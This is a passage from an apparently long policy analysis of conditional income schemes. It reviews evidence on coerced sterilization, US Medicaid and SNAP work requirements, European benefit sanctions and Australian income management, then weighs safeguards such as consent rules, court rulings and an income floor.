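People who were sterilized mostly say they are satisfied, yet whole regions lost confidence in the services that performed the operations. This is partly because the evidence comes from different programs. Bangladesh in the 1980s and Jharkhand in 2018 relied mainly on payments, whereas India in 1976 withheld jobs and medical care, and many patients in Peru were lied to. The regional studies therefore don't show that ordinary payments destroy trust, and the surveys of paid clients provide no reassurance about a program that makes people's income depend on an operation.

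The two methods also cover different people. A survey of clients leaves out people who refused and lost a benefit, people who stayed away from the clinic, and neighbors who saw what happened. The regional studies include all these groups but cannot tell them apart. Leon-Ciliotta and colleagues cite other research from Peru which found that the children of sterilized women later had better health and more schooling, perhaps because their parents had fewer children to support. But child health in the affected municipalities got worse after the disclosure. The sterilizations may have benefited some families, but they damaged clinics that the whole community relied on.

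It is harder to explain why only 7% of sterilized women in India regret the operation when most never heard about alternatives or side effects. Perhaps most would have made the same choice with full information, as the clients in Jharkhand believed. But a woman who never learned about an alternative has less to regret. Low regret is reasonable evidence that the operation turned out well for most women, but it doesn't excuse a clinic that failed to explain it, because nobody knows beforehand which patients will regret it.

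Distrust was visible in India and Peru partly because people could act on it by paying a private doctor or leaving a child unvaccinated. Someone who lives on a conditional income has no other payer to turn to and would keep signing the forms. Their distrust would be more likely to appear as false reports of volunteering or problems hidden from caseworkers. A satisfaction survey run by the paying agency would probably be the worst way to detect it.

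## Work requirements and benefit sanctions in administrative data

An agency's records include the people it has cut off, and researchers can link those records to data on wages or births. Work requirements and benefit sanctions also resemble the conditional proposals more closely than any cash trial does. Adults must report approved activity every month, as they would under the RISE pilots or a strictly enforced participation income, or lose benefits they rely on.

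### Arkansas's Medicaid rule

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to attach a work requirement to Medicaid. Recipients aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month working, looking for work, training or doing community service. The rule exempted full-time students, pregnant women, people with disabilities, people in treatment for substance abuse and those caring for a child or another household member. Recipients had to report online every month, and the state removed anyone who went three months in a year without complying or reporting. By early 2019 it had removed about 18,000 adults, most of whom had never filed a report. A federal judge stopped the program that spring.

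The state's count does not show whether these people found other insurance or a job. To find out, Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed about 3,000 low-income adults by telephone in late 2018 and compared their answers with those from a similar 2016 survey. Because the rule covered one age group in one state, they could compare that group with other Arkansans and with people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. The table gives the percentage with Medicaid or subsidized private insurance, which Arkansas used to cover most of the people it had added to Medicaid.

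| Group | 2016 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, aged 30–49 (under the rule) | 70.5 | 63.7 | −6.8 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8 | 55.7 | +3.9 |
| Other three states, aged 30–49 | 59.0 | 60.4 | +1.4 |
| Other three states, other ages | 46.2 | 44.9 | −1.3 |

Coverage in the target group fell by 10.7 points relative to other Arkansans. In the other three states, the same age group gained 2.7 points relative to other ages. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference, 13.4 points, or 13.2 after adjustment for education, sex and similar characteristics. Only about half of this estimate is the observed fall in the target group's coverage, and the rest comes from changes in the comparison groups. The uncertainty range around the estimate is 3 to 23 points. The share of people with no insurance rose by about 7 points.

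Employment did not improve. The share of the target group working at least 20 hours a week fell from 42.4% to 38.9%, and the other groups had similar declines. State and federal officials replied that a few months was too short a test. Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, therefore surveyed people again in late 2019, 18 months after the rule began, and still found no gain in jobs. They concluded that coverage had recovered most of its losses after the court order, although the coverage rate in the target group had risen back only to 66.1%.

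Among people who had lost coverage in the previous year, half reported serious trouble paying medical debts, 56% had delayed care because of its cost, and 64% had delayed taking medicine. People who had kept their coverage reported these problems much less often. Some people would have lost coverage without the rule, so these figures describe the experience of losing Medicaid rather than the harm the rule caused.

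### Failing the condition and failing to prove it

Before Arkansas's work requirement took effect, nearly 97% of low-income residents in the target age group already met it or should have been exempt, so it could change the behavior of only about 3 in 100. In 2018, 3.9% did not meet it. Even if all of them had lost coverage, they would account for less than a third of the estimated 13-point fall in coverage.

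People's answers suggest why the others lost coverage. Only 49.3% of those whom the state had told to report their activities did so regularly. The rest most often said they hadn't reported because they thought they did not meet the requirement. Only 22 people gave that reason, but their other answers indicated that all 22 did meet it. About a third of those who did not report regularly blamed a lack of internet access, and 18% found the process confusing. A third of the people in the age group with this coverage had heard nothing about the rule.

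Survey respondents may exaggerate, as the Malawian schoolgirls did about their attendance, and only 14% of the people contacted in Arkansas completed the survey. But even if twice as many people had failed the condition as the answers imply, they would account for only about 60% of the estimated loss. The state's records are also consistent with paperwork being the cause, since most of the people it removed had never filed a report.

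The same arithmetic applies to any condition that nearly everybody meets. Suppose 97 of 100 adults comply and the system fails to recognize the proof of one complier in 20. The payer then cuts off about five people who complied and at most three who did not. For a participation income as broad as Atkinson's, wrongly cutting off people who comply is the main risk. Stricter reporting would catch more people who do not comply, but it would probably also cut off more who do.

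### The time limit on food aid

Since 1996, SNAP has had a time limit for adults without dependents, which the government suspends in places with few jobs. Virginia's suspension ended in October 2013. At that time the limit did not apply to people aged 50 or over, so *Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray, Leive and colleagues, 2023) compares recipients just below that age with recipients just above it, who are otherwise much alike. The study links the state's SNAP records to its earnings records, so it does not rely on self-reports.

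After 18 months, the rule had raised the share of existing recipients who left the program by 23 percentage points, from about 36% to about 59%. Among all adults subject to it, participation fell by 53%. The study detected no effect on employment, although some versions of the analysis suggested higher earnings. Homeless people were especially likely to lose their food aid. State earnings records omit cash jobs and most self-employment, so the study could have missed some informal work, but such work would have to be very common to make up for a loss on this scale.

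Harris (2021) used national survey data in *Do SNAP Work Requirements Work?* and did find a gain in employment of a little over one percentage point among the adults affected. This is compatible with the single-state result, because an effect that small is hard to detect in one state. Together, the two results suggest that the time limit moves a few people into work while many more lose their food aid.

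The 2025 tax and spending law extended SNAP's work rule to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14. According to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), an Associated Press report, the number of people on SNAP fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona the number roughly halved, and officials there blamed the state's difficulty implementing the new requirements. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the work rule from that of the law's other changes to SNAP, but the officials' explanation suggests that many people in Arizona lost food aid for administrative reasons.

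### Sanctions in Britain, Germany and Switzerland

European governments more often cut a benefit for some weeks than end it. In Britain, a sanction usually removes the part of Universal Credit meant for food and bills and leaves the parts for rent and children. In recent years, about nine in ten of these sanctions have been for missing an appointment. Some of the people sanctioned were avoiding work, but many others had forgotten, were ill or had not seen the message about the appointment, and the records don't show which.

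British evidence on employment is mostly unfavorable to sanctions. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in *Benefit Sanctions* (2016) that sanctions on people claiming because of illness or disability reduced the time they spent in work. Rachel Loopstra and colleagues (2015) compared local areas and found that when sanctions rose, more people stopped claiming, but most of them did not report having found a job. The Department for Work and Pensions studied sanctions under Universal Credit but at first refused to release the study. The draft, published in 2023, found that sanctioned claimants moved into work more slowly than they otherwise would have and earned less once they had a job.

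Evan Williams (2021) found that doctors prescribed more antidepressants in areas and periods with more sanctions. Local job losses could raise both figures. Williams adjusted for economic conditions, but data on whole areas cannot show that the people who were sanctioned were the ones who became depressed.

Germany had much harsher rules for young welfare recipients until its Constitutional Court limited sanctions in 2019. Someone under 25 who refused a job or a course could lose the whole cash allowance for three months, and after a second refusal the rent payment as well. In *The Impact of Sanctions for Young Welfare Recipients*, Van den Berg, Uhlendorff and Wolff (2022) used official records to follow young men. They found that sanctions led the men to take jobs sooner, but the jobs paid less, and the men became more likely to leave the labor force.

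Similar results come from Switzerland, where register data distinguish warnings from actual benefit cuts. Arni, Lalive and van Ours (2013), in *How Effective Are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?*, found that both sped up the return to work. But both also lowered later earnings, and cuts shortened the time people kept their jobs. Overall, a sanction reduced a person's income after unemployment.

So sanctions can affect employment. In Germany and Switzerland, they pushed people to accept jobs they would otherwise have turned down or found later. In all these studies, people usually had a vacancy to accept, even if a poor one. Without vacancies, sanctions would only have reduced people's income and led some to leave the labor force.

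Australia has tried to automate part of this work with a system that suspends or cancels payments when a jobseeker misses a requirement. In *Mutual obligation, activation, compliance and enforcement*, an Australian parliamentary committee called the approach to obligations "ineffective, self-defeating" and said that most people in the system wanted to work and were making a genuine effort. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that officials had unlawfully canceled the payments of 964 people. Since 2022 the law had required somebody to consider the person's circumstances first, but the software kept canceling payments without that step. If software checked whether people met the conditions of a participation income, one error could likewise affect many of them before anyone noticed it.

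### The case for the 1996 American reform

Defenders of conditions rely most on the 1996 law that replaced open-ended cash welfare with TANF, which has work requirements and a time limit. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Five Key Moments* (2026) describes a hearing for the law's thirtieth anniversary, where Republican members credited it with raising employment among single mothers by nearly 40% in four years. The number of recipients has fallen by 85%, from 13.7 million in 1995 to 2.1 million today.

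One witness, Misty Kelso, had been a single mother on government assistance, which she said kept her "stuck for a long time." She said work gave her purpose and a community. Kai-Fu Lee and Susskind hope a condition on income could provide the same benefits without a labor market. Kelso got them from a job, though, and she also said that lacking childcare and a car had held her back.

A fall in the number of recipients is weaker evidence because it includes everyone who left, with or without a job. Missy Hanks, a social worker in Alabama in 1996, told the same hearing that some clients gave up the cash, saying it was not worth the effort of meeting the requirement. They are the third group in Das and colleagues' model, households that decline the money. The committee presents their choice as a reason to extend work requirements to food aid and Medicaid, so that people cannot avoid the rule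 by living on other benefits. This extension would make the condition harder to escape, and so more coercive.

Randomized trials support defenders of work requirements on employment. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, California assigned some parents on welfare by lottery to a program that required them to look for work or study. In Riverside County, which pressed people hardest to take a job quickly, the program raised earnings by 49% over three years. The National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies tested 11 mandatory programs on more than 40,000 people during the 1990s and followed them for five years. Nearly all the programs raised employment and earnings at first. The most effective, in Portland, Oregon, raised earnings by about 25% over the five years. In most places the gains shrank as parents in the comparison group found jobs too.

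These programs seldom made families better off, because benefits fell by about as much as earnings rose. Sommers and colleagues likewise summarize research on food aid and cash welfare as showing a modest, short-term rise in employment and no rise in income. A trial in Minnesota separated the effect of a work requirement from that of a financial incentive. One group stayed on the old rules, another could keep more of their benefit while working, and a third had the same incentive plus a duty to take part in employment services. The incentive accounted for most of the increase in family income. Adding the duty led more parents to work full time but did not raise income further.

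That is still a success for people who value work in itself or think recipients owe an effort. Some defenders also want changes that have little to do with enforcement. In *Nic Dunn Statement for the Record*, submitted to the subcommittee, Dunn (2026) praised the 1996 reform and asked Congress to extend its principles. He named as obstacles to work both "benefit cliffs", where a raise leaves a family poorer, and the administrative burden of dealing with many agencies at once. The federal government has more than 80 means-tested programs. Work requirements usually add to the administrative burden.

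### How much depended on jobs being available

The 1996 law took effect during a long boom. American unemployment fell from 5.4% in 1996 to 4.0% in 2000, so recipients who had to find work could usually find some. Congress had also greatly enlarged the Earned Income Tax Credit in 1993. Economists still disagree about how much each of these factors contributed to the rise in single mothers' employment. Meyer and Rosenbaum (2001) attributed more than 60% of the increase between 1984 and 1996 to the tax credit and other tax changes. Henrik Kleven later argued that the tax credit had little effect and that welfare reform and the strong economy explain the increase. Both accounts attribute some of the increase to causes other than the work requirement.

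Comparing the same kind of program in places with more and less unemployment is a better way to isolate the role of jobs. Bloom, Hill and Riccio (2003) pooled randomized trials of mandatory welfare-to-work programs covering about 69,000 people at 59 local offices. On average, the programs raised a person's earnings by $879 over two years. The effect was about $94 smaller for each additional percentage point of local unemployment. If that relationship held, five more points of unemployment would remove more than half of the gain, and a little over nine points would remove all of it. Extrapolating that far is risky because few of the offices were in places with very high unemployment, and Anthropic's worst scenario for the United States, with unprecedented unemployment, lies well beyond the range they covered.

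In the early 1980s, West Virginia tested a work requirement while it had the highest unemployment in the country. The state required mothers on welfare to work unpaid for public agencies and charities, for a number of hours equal to their benefit divided by the minimum wage. Researchers at MDRC compared mothers assigned to the program by lottery with mothers left out, and found that those in the program were no more likely to find a paid job afterward. Participants in the unpaid work programs of that period often thought the requirement was fair, though many felt that the agencies benefited more than they did.

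A condition on income after automation would look more like West Virginia's program than Riverside's. Its supporters could not claim that it leads to a job, so they would have to justify the work for its own sake, as White does. The participants' opinion gives his argument some support, provided the work is useful.

Pushing people to search harder can also shift jobs from one job seeker to another without creating more of them. In a French experiment, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young graduates in each town who were offered intensive help with job search. Graduates who got the help found jobs sooner, partly at the expense of those who did not, and this displacement was strongest where the labor market was weak. The program did not threaten sanctions, but a sanction that makes people search harder would run into the same shortage of jobs. An ordinary evaluation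 would include the jobs that participants gained but not the ones that other people lost as a result.

TANF, which was designed to push people toward jobs, did not expand much when jobs disappeared, a serious problem for people with no other support. From the end of 2007 to the end of 2009, the number of unemployed Americans nearly doubled. SNAP, which had suspended its time limit in most places, grew by about 45%, while TANF grew by about 13%. TANF's reach has also shrunk over the long run. In 1996 the program it replaced reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children, and by the early 2020s TANF reached about 21. Its defenders can fairly say that many of the families it did not reach had found work.

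### Compulsory income management in the Northern Territory

Other conditions control how people spend their income. In 2007, after an inquiry into child abuse, the Australian government took emergency powers over remote Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory. One measure, income management, set aside half of each resident's welfare payments for essentials such as food, rent and clothing. Residents could not spend that half on alcohol, tobacco, gambling or pornography. Unlike a labeled transfer, which only suggests a use for the money, income management enforced one. It applied to everyone on welfare in the chosen communities, however well they managed their money, and the government suspended the Racial Discrimination Act to allow it.

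Officials introduced the scheme in one group of communities after another, which let researchers compare babies whose mothers came under it during pregnancy with babies born before it arrived. Doyle, Schurer and Silburn (2022), in *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reform*, found that the babies exposed to the scheme were lighter by roughly 100 grams on average, and that more of them were below the threshold for low birth weight. They should have been heavier if their families bought more food and less alcohol and tobacco. The difference is substantial, about half the effect of smoking throughout pregnancy, which lowers birth weight by around 200 grams.

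The government's other emergency measures, such as alcohol bans and extra police, are unlikely to explain the harm to pregnancies, because income management reached communities on its own timetable. It is less clear how the scheme caused that harm. The total payment had not changed, so the researchers suspect that families lost access to some of their money while the system was starting up, or that the disruption caused stress. In a related study, Cobb-Clark, Kettlewell and colleagues found that school attendance also fell in the first months and later returned to its earlier level without rising above it.

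In 2010 the government replaced the original scheme with one that applied across the whole territory and selected people by the type and length of their benefit. The new rules did not mention race, but about nine in ten of the people they covered were Aboriginal, compared with about three in ten of the territory's population. An official evaluation by Bray, Gray and colleagues (2014) found no substantial evidence that the scheme had changed how people spent their money or managed their families, though some participants, mostly those who had joined voluntarily, said they felt better off. A voluntary scheme may help people who want to limit their own spending, but that does not justify imposing it on others.

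### The American Medicaid requirement enacted in 2025

Arkansas's experiment is becoming national policy. The 80-hour rule that Congress enacted in 2025 covers people aged 19 to 64 whom the Affordable Care Act added to Medicaid, a group of nearly 20 million in 2025. Benefit Bull's *Medicaid Work Requirements Start No Later Than January 1, 2027* (2026), a commercial guide to the federal rule, lists exemptions for people who are pregnant or have recently given birth, people who are medically frail, and parents and carers of a child of 13 or younger or of a person with a disability.

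The federal government has softened the deadline of January 1, 2027. On November 13, 2026, Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, reported that states could take an optional grace period until June 30. During it they would still check whether people meet the requirement but would not have to refuse or end coverage for those who do not. In early December the position was as follows:

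- States have until December 11 to decide whether to use the grace period, and about a dozen have said they will.
- Some states started the requirement early. Iowa, which was due to begin on December 1, declined the extra time.
- States that did not expand Medicaid, including Texas and Florida, will mostly have no requirement.
- Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes.

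A trial period without penalties is an improvement on Arkansas's approach because states can find out how many people their systems wrongly mark as noncompliant before anyone loses coverage. It will help only if states investigate those cases. The law also requires states to recheck the eligibility of people in this group twice a year instead of once, which doubles the number of times someone can fail to prove that they comply.

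Supporters expect the requirement to save $300 billion over ten years, according to ABC News, a figure hard to reconcile with a rule that nearly everybody meets. If 3.9% of people failed it, as Sommers and colleagues found in Arkansas, about 780,000 of the 20 million would lose coverage. For the savings to reach $30 billion a year, each of them would have to cost Medicaid more than $38,000 a year, several times what it spends on a typical adult. Arkansas may not represent the country, and its rule covered a narrower age group. But unless far more people fail the requirement than the Arkansas survey found, savings on that scale must come largely from people who meet it but lose coverage or never apply.

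### The Milburn review in Britain

Britain is considering a condition tied to a state guarantee for young people. Alan Milburn, a former health secretary, led a review of the roughly one million people aged 16 to 24 who are not in education, employment or training. The Department for Work and Pensions published it as *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (2026) on November 17. *Milburn Review* (Elton, 2026) puts the cost of the package at £5.8 billion. Its main element is an "Opportunity Guarantee", a legal right to a route into work, education or training, with the support needed to take it up.

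In return, young people would have a duty to engage. *Re:Act Milburn Review* (Hill, 2026), written for a think tank that favors conditions, describes a Youth Allowance that would replace Universal Credit for people under 25. It would pay the same standard rate, without the extra amount that people with health problems can now get, and the state could withdraw it from those who do not engage with employment services. The change would also apply to existing claimants, so some people would receive less than now. A separate, more generous benefit would support the small number who will probably never be able to work.

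For a young person with health problems who already receives the extra amount, the proposal both adds a condition and lowers the payment. Judged against the statistical baseline, meaning what people have come to expect, that is closer to a threat than an offer. Supporters could answer that many young people would gain more from the new services than they lose in cash, which may be true of those who get a suitable place.

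Hill welcomes the withdrawal rule, arguing that conditions help people into work. Turn2us, a charity that helps people in financial difficulty, welcomes the same review because it reads the text as accepting that sanctions do not work. The charity reports that Milburn wants repeated attempts to re-engage a young person before any financial penalty, and sanctions that are "rare and reviewed regularly". The German results for people under 25 fall between these positions, since sanctions moved some young men into jobs sooner and others out of the labor force.

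It is still unclear how rare sanctions would be. A minister said on November 26 that the department currently sets neither a target nor a maximum rate for sanctions, according to UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026). He promised "clear and reasonable expectations" and consequences for young people who persistently refuse support without good reason. The government plans to publish a White Paper, a formal statement of proposed legislation, in the new year. For now, young people keep their current benefits, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *The independent Young People and Work Review* (2026).

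In the *Work and Pensions Secretary statement on the Milburn review* (2026), Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the House of Commons that "opportunity must be matched by responsibility" and accepted the guarantee. Pairing the two partly meets White's requirement that people should have decent opportunities to contribute before the state demands a contribution. Neither Arkansas nor the new Medicaid law guarantees anyone a place. If Britain's duty takes effect before the places exist, young people would be in the position of West Virginia's mothers, but without even an unpaid job.

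In *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, Lee Seng Kiat (2026), who sits on the executive committee of the Basic Income Earth Network, asks what would follow if Milburn's proposed "AI Youth Observatory" found that entry-level jobs were shrinking. He thinks it could then become unsustainable to make young people's survival depend on participation as the government defines it. He also objects that "employment, education and training" leaves out parenting and care, which Atkinson's list included.

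The guarantee could survive a shortage of entry-level jobs for a time, because it also promises college places and training. But as fewer of those courses led to a job, the duty would increasingly require young people to prepare for work that employers no longer offered. Britain could avoid that by counting care and community work as participation. It would then face the problem of checking what people do at home, which De Wispelaere and Stirton raised.

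## Safeguards against coercive conditions, tested on the proposals

A federal judge stopped Arkansas's work rule, and Delhi's sterilization certificates disappeared after voters removed the government. In both cases, people had already lost medical care. Legislators, courts and international bodies have tried to write protections that take effect earlier, usually after a scandal and most often about sterilization.

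### American consent rules for sterilization

In June 1973, staff of a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, took two Black sisters, Minnie Lee Relf, 14, and Mary Alice Relf, 12, to a hospital where a doctor sterilized them. Their mother could not read and had marked the consent form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. Their sister Katie escaped the operation by locking herself in her room.

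In the lawsuit that followed, *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), Judge Gerhard Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that federal programs were paying to sterilize 100,000 to 150,000 low-income people each year, and that an unknown number had agreed under threat of losing welfare benefits. Women giving birth on Medicaid were the most frequent targets. One doctor had refused to treat a patient, Mrs. Waters, unless she let him tie her tubes after the birth.

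Congress had already forbidden such threats, and the government's new consent form stated that a patient could change her mind without losing benefits. Gesell noticed that a doctor could still use the threat to get her to sign in the first place. He therefore required staff to tell patients aloud, at the outset, that refusing would not cost them any federal benefit, and to print the same assurance at the top of the form. He also barred the use of federal family planning money to sterilize minors and mentally incompetent people. Because he relied on existing statutes and not on the Constitution, he did not decide whether Congress could fund involuntary sterilization.

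The government issued revised regulations a month later and left out the spoken assurance. The required wait between consent and surgery was only 72 hours, according to Science for the People's *Fighting Sterilization Abuse*. Federal auditors then looked at four of the twelve regions of the Indian Health Service, which provides medical care to Native Americans. GAO's *Investigation of Allegations Concerning Indian Health Service* (1976) reported 3,406 sterilizations in those regions over three years, including those of 36 women under 21, whom a moratorium should have protected. The National Library of Medicine's *1976* describes all 3,406 operations as done without permission. But the auditors counted operations and checked paperwork without interviewing the women, so we can't tell from their figure how many had agreed.

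The rules that lasted date from November 1978, and the Public Health Service (2000) edition sets them out in full:

- The patient must be at least 21 and must wait at least 30 days after signing. The consent expires after 180 days.
- Nobody may take consent from a woman in labor or seeking an abortion, or from anyone affected by alcohol or drugs.
- Staff must explain the alternatives, the permanence of the operation and the right to refuse without losing benefits.
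- The surgeon must repeat the assurance about benefits shortly before operating, and sign to confirm it.
- Programs may not sterilize prisoners or patients confined in mental hospitals at all.

A program cannot use federal money for the operation without the completed form, so a hospital that skips a step risks not being paid. Tying payment to proof is probably the most useful part of the design, because it makes the provider responsible for the paperwork. The 30-day wait was still in force in June 2026, according to *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

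The rules worked less well where no federal money was involved. California's prisons used state money for sterilizations, under state regulations with their own consent form, waiting period and approval process. The California State Auditor's *Sterilization of Female Inmates* (2014) examined 144 tubal ligations over eight years and found faulty consent in 39 of them. In 27 cases the surgeon had not signed the form, in 18 the waiting period may have been violated, and 6 had both faults. All but one of the 144 operations lacked the required approvals. Prison staff often requested approval for a cesarean section without mentioning that the woman would also be sterilized. The operations became much rarer after a legal advocacy group complained, and the last took place in 2011. A lawyer for the prison health service argued that the consent rules applied only to hospitals, although prison employees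 had obtained at least 19 of the 39 faulty consents.

The federal rules also make the operation harder to get for women who want it. About half of tubal surgery in the United States takes place just after childbirth. A woman on Medicaid who wants it then must sign the Medicaid form during pregnancy, which requires prenatal care, as *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* points out. A woman with private insurance does not face the federal wait. *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* reports that 30% to 50% of patients who ask for permanent contraception after giving birth leave the hospital without it, more than 350,000 a year. According to the same paper, several studies found that a missing Medicaid form was the most common reason.

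It is uncertain how far the rule is to blame. *Association between neighborhood disadvantage and fulfillment of desired postpartum sterilization* found no significant gap between Medicaid and private patients after adjusting for differences between patients and between doctors. It suggests that Medicaid may stand in for factors such as poor prenatal care. But women without prenatal care are the ones who cannot sign in time, so adjusting for it could hide part of the rule's effect. *Suggestions for political reparations for reproductive abuses against Black women* argues that protection has gone too far and now keeps women from care they want. Unlike a 30-day wait, which can prevent a woman from getting the operation, a spoken assurance that benefits are safe delays nobody.

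### International standards and American aid

In 1994, 179 governments at the International Conference on Population and Development in Cairo adopted a Programme of Action that turned family planning away from population targets and toward what individuals wanted. It opposed giving providers quotas for recruiting clients and encouraged governments to rely mostly on education and voluntary measures instead of incentives and penalties. Decades of campaigns like India's, and pressure from women's health organizations, had prompted the change.

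The program was not a treaty and set no penalties. India ended its central targets two years later, but Peru began its sterilization campaign at about the same time, and China kept its one-child rule for another two decades. Woskie and Roseman quote the researcher Leigh Senderowicz, who judged the shift "more successful rhetorically than substantively" because governments changed their language more than how they ran and measured programs.

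In 1998, after reports from Peru, Congress passed a more enforceable safeguard, the Tiahrt amendment, which covers family planning projects that receive American aid. These projects may not set quotas for providers, pay people to accept contraception, or reward staff for reaching a target. They may not deny anyone health care or welfare for refusing contraception, and they must explain the method a person chooses. The United States Agency for International Development had to report violations to Congress.

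The amendment addresses the failures in Bangladesh almost one by one, including the withheld food aid. But its ban on rewards for meeting a target still seems to allow a flat fee per patient, like the ones Bangladesh's recruiters earned. It also does not affect what a government does with its own money, so India could go on paying. In 2025 the United States canceled most of its foreign family planning grants, so the amendment applies to much less funding.

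In 2014 the UN human rights office and six other UN agencies published a joint statement on sterilization, prompted by continuing reports of abuse, including against women with HIV and Indigenous women. The statement treats sterilization as coerced when anyone uses financial or other incentives, misinformation or intimidation to compel it. Bioethicists usually classify an incentive that a person could resist as manipulation, which may be acceptable in public health. Woskie and Roseman observe that sterilization is unusual because the standard puts such influence in the same category as threats. The statement applies only to sterilization, so it does not cover payments for implants or IUDs. It is also not legally binding, and the payments to most of India's sterilized women show that it has changed little.

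### Court rulings in India and Germany

In January 2012 a surgeon in Bihar sterilized 53 women in about two hours, at night, in a school building, by flashlight. Devika Biswas, a health activist, petitioned India's Supreme Court, which learned of the deaths in Chhattisgarh while the case was pending. In September 2016 the court held that India's constitutional right to life includes reproductive rights. It told the government to end sterilization camps within three years and told the states not to set even informal targets, because targets lead health workers to compel people to be sterilized. It also wanted patients to have about an hour to reconsider after the procedure was explained, much less than the American 30 days.

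The camps have become a small part of India's program. The ban on targets was less effective, as Madhya Pradesh's 2020 order on vasectomy recruiters showed. The court did not end the payments.

On November 5, 2019, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on conditions attached to a basic income. A man on welfare had turned down a warehouse job and then a trial placement, and the job center had cut his allowance of 391 euros a month by 30% and later by 60%. The court held that human dignity and the constitution's commitment to a welfare state entitle everyone in need to a minimum income. The legislature may still require people to help end their own need, for instance by looking for work, and may enforce this by proportionate means. The longer a sanction has been in law, the more the legislature must rely on evidence rather than assumptions to justify it.

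By that standard the court allowed cuts of up to 30%, as long as there were exceptions for hardship and the cut ended when the person cooperated. It rejected cuts of 60% or 100% on the evidence then available, and it also rejected the fixed three-month duration. As an exception, the state may withdraw the whole payment from someone who refuses an actual, reasonable job that would pay enough to live on, because that person could secure their own minimum. In a country with few jobs, this exception would apply to almost nobody.

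The limit has survived, but in a somewhat weaker form. The case concerned people aged 25 and over, but officials also stopped applying the harsher rules for younger people. A 2023 reform set benefit cuts at 10%, 20% and 30%. In 2024, however, parliament built on the court's exception by allowing job centers to stop the standard allowance for up to two months when people persistently refused a reasonable job. A government bill in late 2025 would have gone further by letting job centers stop payments to people who repeatedly missed appointments.

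Germany's protection is the strongest of these because the principles behind it are in articles that parliament may not amend, whereas Gesell's ruling depended on statutes that Congress could rewrite. The German parliament still decides how large the minimum is, though, and 70% of a low allowance might not be enough to live on.

### Design safeguards and the failures they answer

The most important safeguard is an income floor that no condition can reduce. It has to cover food, housing and medical care for recipients and their children, because Delhi's officials got their power from controlling those things. Germany's 30% limit on cuts leaves a floor of 70%. Under the RISE pilots, a cut of 8.3% for each consecutive missed week would add up to more than 30% in the fourth week and keep reducing the payment toward zero. Any condition should apply only to a bonus above the floor, and a separate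 agency should run housing and medical care, so that one missed appointment cannot affect all three.

Some conditions should be banned even when they apply only to a bonus. Payments for sterilization or for staying away from protests would do harm even if each recipient agreed freely, so a rule should protect the body, reproduction, speech and political activity. American courts protect these only in part. In 1958 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made veterans swear a loyalty oath to get a tax exemption, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ended Florida's drug tests for all welfare applicants. But in 1970 the Supreme Court let Maryland cap welfare payments regardless of family size, and a year later it let New York stop payments to a mother who refused a caseworker's home visit. A country that wanted to rule out family caps would have to do so explicitly.

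Universal coverage helps counter governments' tendency to impose conditions on people with little political influence. In Singapore, the school privilege for graduates' children affected many families, and public anger ended it, but the sterilization grant for poorer couples met less resistance. Judges and legislators would probably keep monthly reports short if they and their children had to file them too. The pressure would still be unequal, because a rich person could ignore the condition.

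A ban on quotas addresses the worst abuses in India and Bangladesh. It should cover sanctions as well as sign-ups, and fees per case as well as fixed targets. A savings forecast can also act as a quota. If a finance ministry has counted on a work rule to save $300 billion, officials who rarely remove people wrongly may appear to be failing.

The usual safeguard against wrongful cuts is a hearing before the money stops. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court treated welfare as a legal entitlement of those who qualify. As Batenhorst explains in the N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change, the court weighed the recipient's interest in keeping the benefit against the government's interest in deciding quickly. It was influenced by the risk that a cut could leave an eligible person with nothing to live on while they waited. The state must therefore give notice and reasons, and let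 the person answer before an impartial official.

That right depends on a legal entitlement to the benefit, and the 1996 welfare law declared that TANF created none. Even a secure right to a hearing has limited value if people must request one. A third of the people Arkansas's rule could affect had not heard of it, and few of them would have requested a hearing. A better rule would continue payments until an official had spoken to the person, and would require the agency to prove that the person had failed to meet the condition. Australia's software skipped a legally required check of people's circumstances, so someone outside the agency also has to monitor the agency's decisions.

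The last safeguard is that only a legislature, voting in public, can add or change a condition. The shadow conditions Cookson documented in Peru came from local staff, and Delhi's came from administrative orders. A public list of conditions, with penalties for staff who demand anything else, would help in both cases. But a legislature can pass a bad law openly, as Maharashtra's did in 1976. Sweden changes its constitution only if parliament passes the same text twice with an election in between, and a country could require the same before narrowing an income floor. Voters could then object while they still had influence over policy.

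### A floor of 900 and a bonus of 100

Suppose the payer offers 1,000 a month and asks for 10 hours of activity a week. In one version the whole payment depends on doing the activity, and in the other only 100 of it does. The table uses the logarithmic measure of burden from the earlier example. It also assumes, as in the Arkansas arithmetic, that 3 of 100 adults do not comply and that the system wrongly records 5 who do as noncompliant.

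| | All 1,000 conditional | Floor of 900, bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Left for a refuser with no other income | 0 | 900 |
| Highest burden accepted, other income 200 | 1.79 | 0.09 |
| Highest burden accepted, other income 3,000 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Pay per hour for 10 hours a week | About 23 | About 2.30 |
| Taken each month from the 5 who complied | 5,000 | 500 |
| Taken each month from the 3 who did not | 3,000 | 300 |

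With a floor, a person with 200 of other income will accept only about a twentieth of the burden they would accept without it. The poorer person will still accept a heavier burden than the richer one, but the ratio falls from about six to about three and a half. Somebody with no other income would have to accept almost anything without the floor, but with it would refuse any burden worse than losing a tenth of their income.

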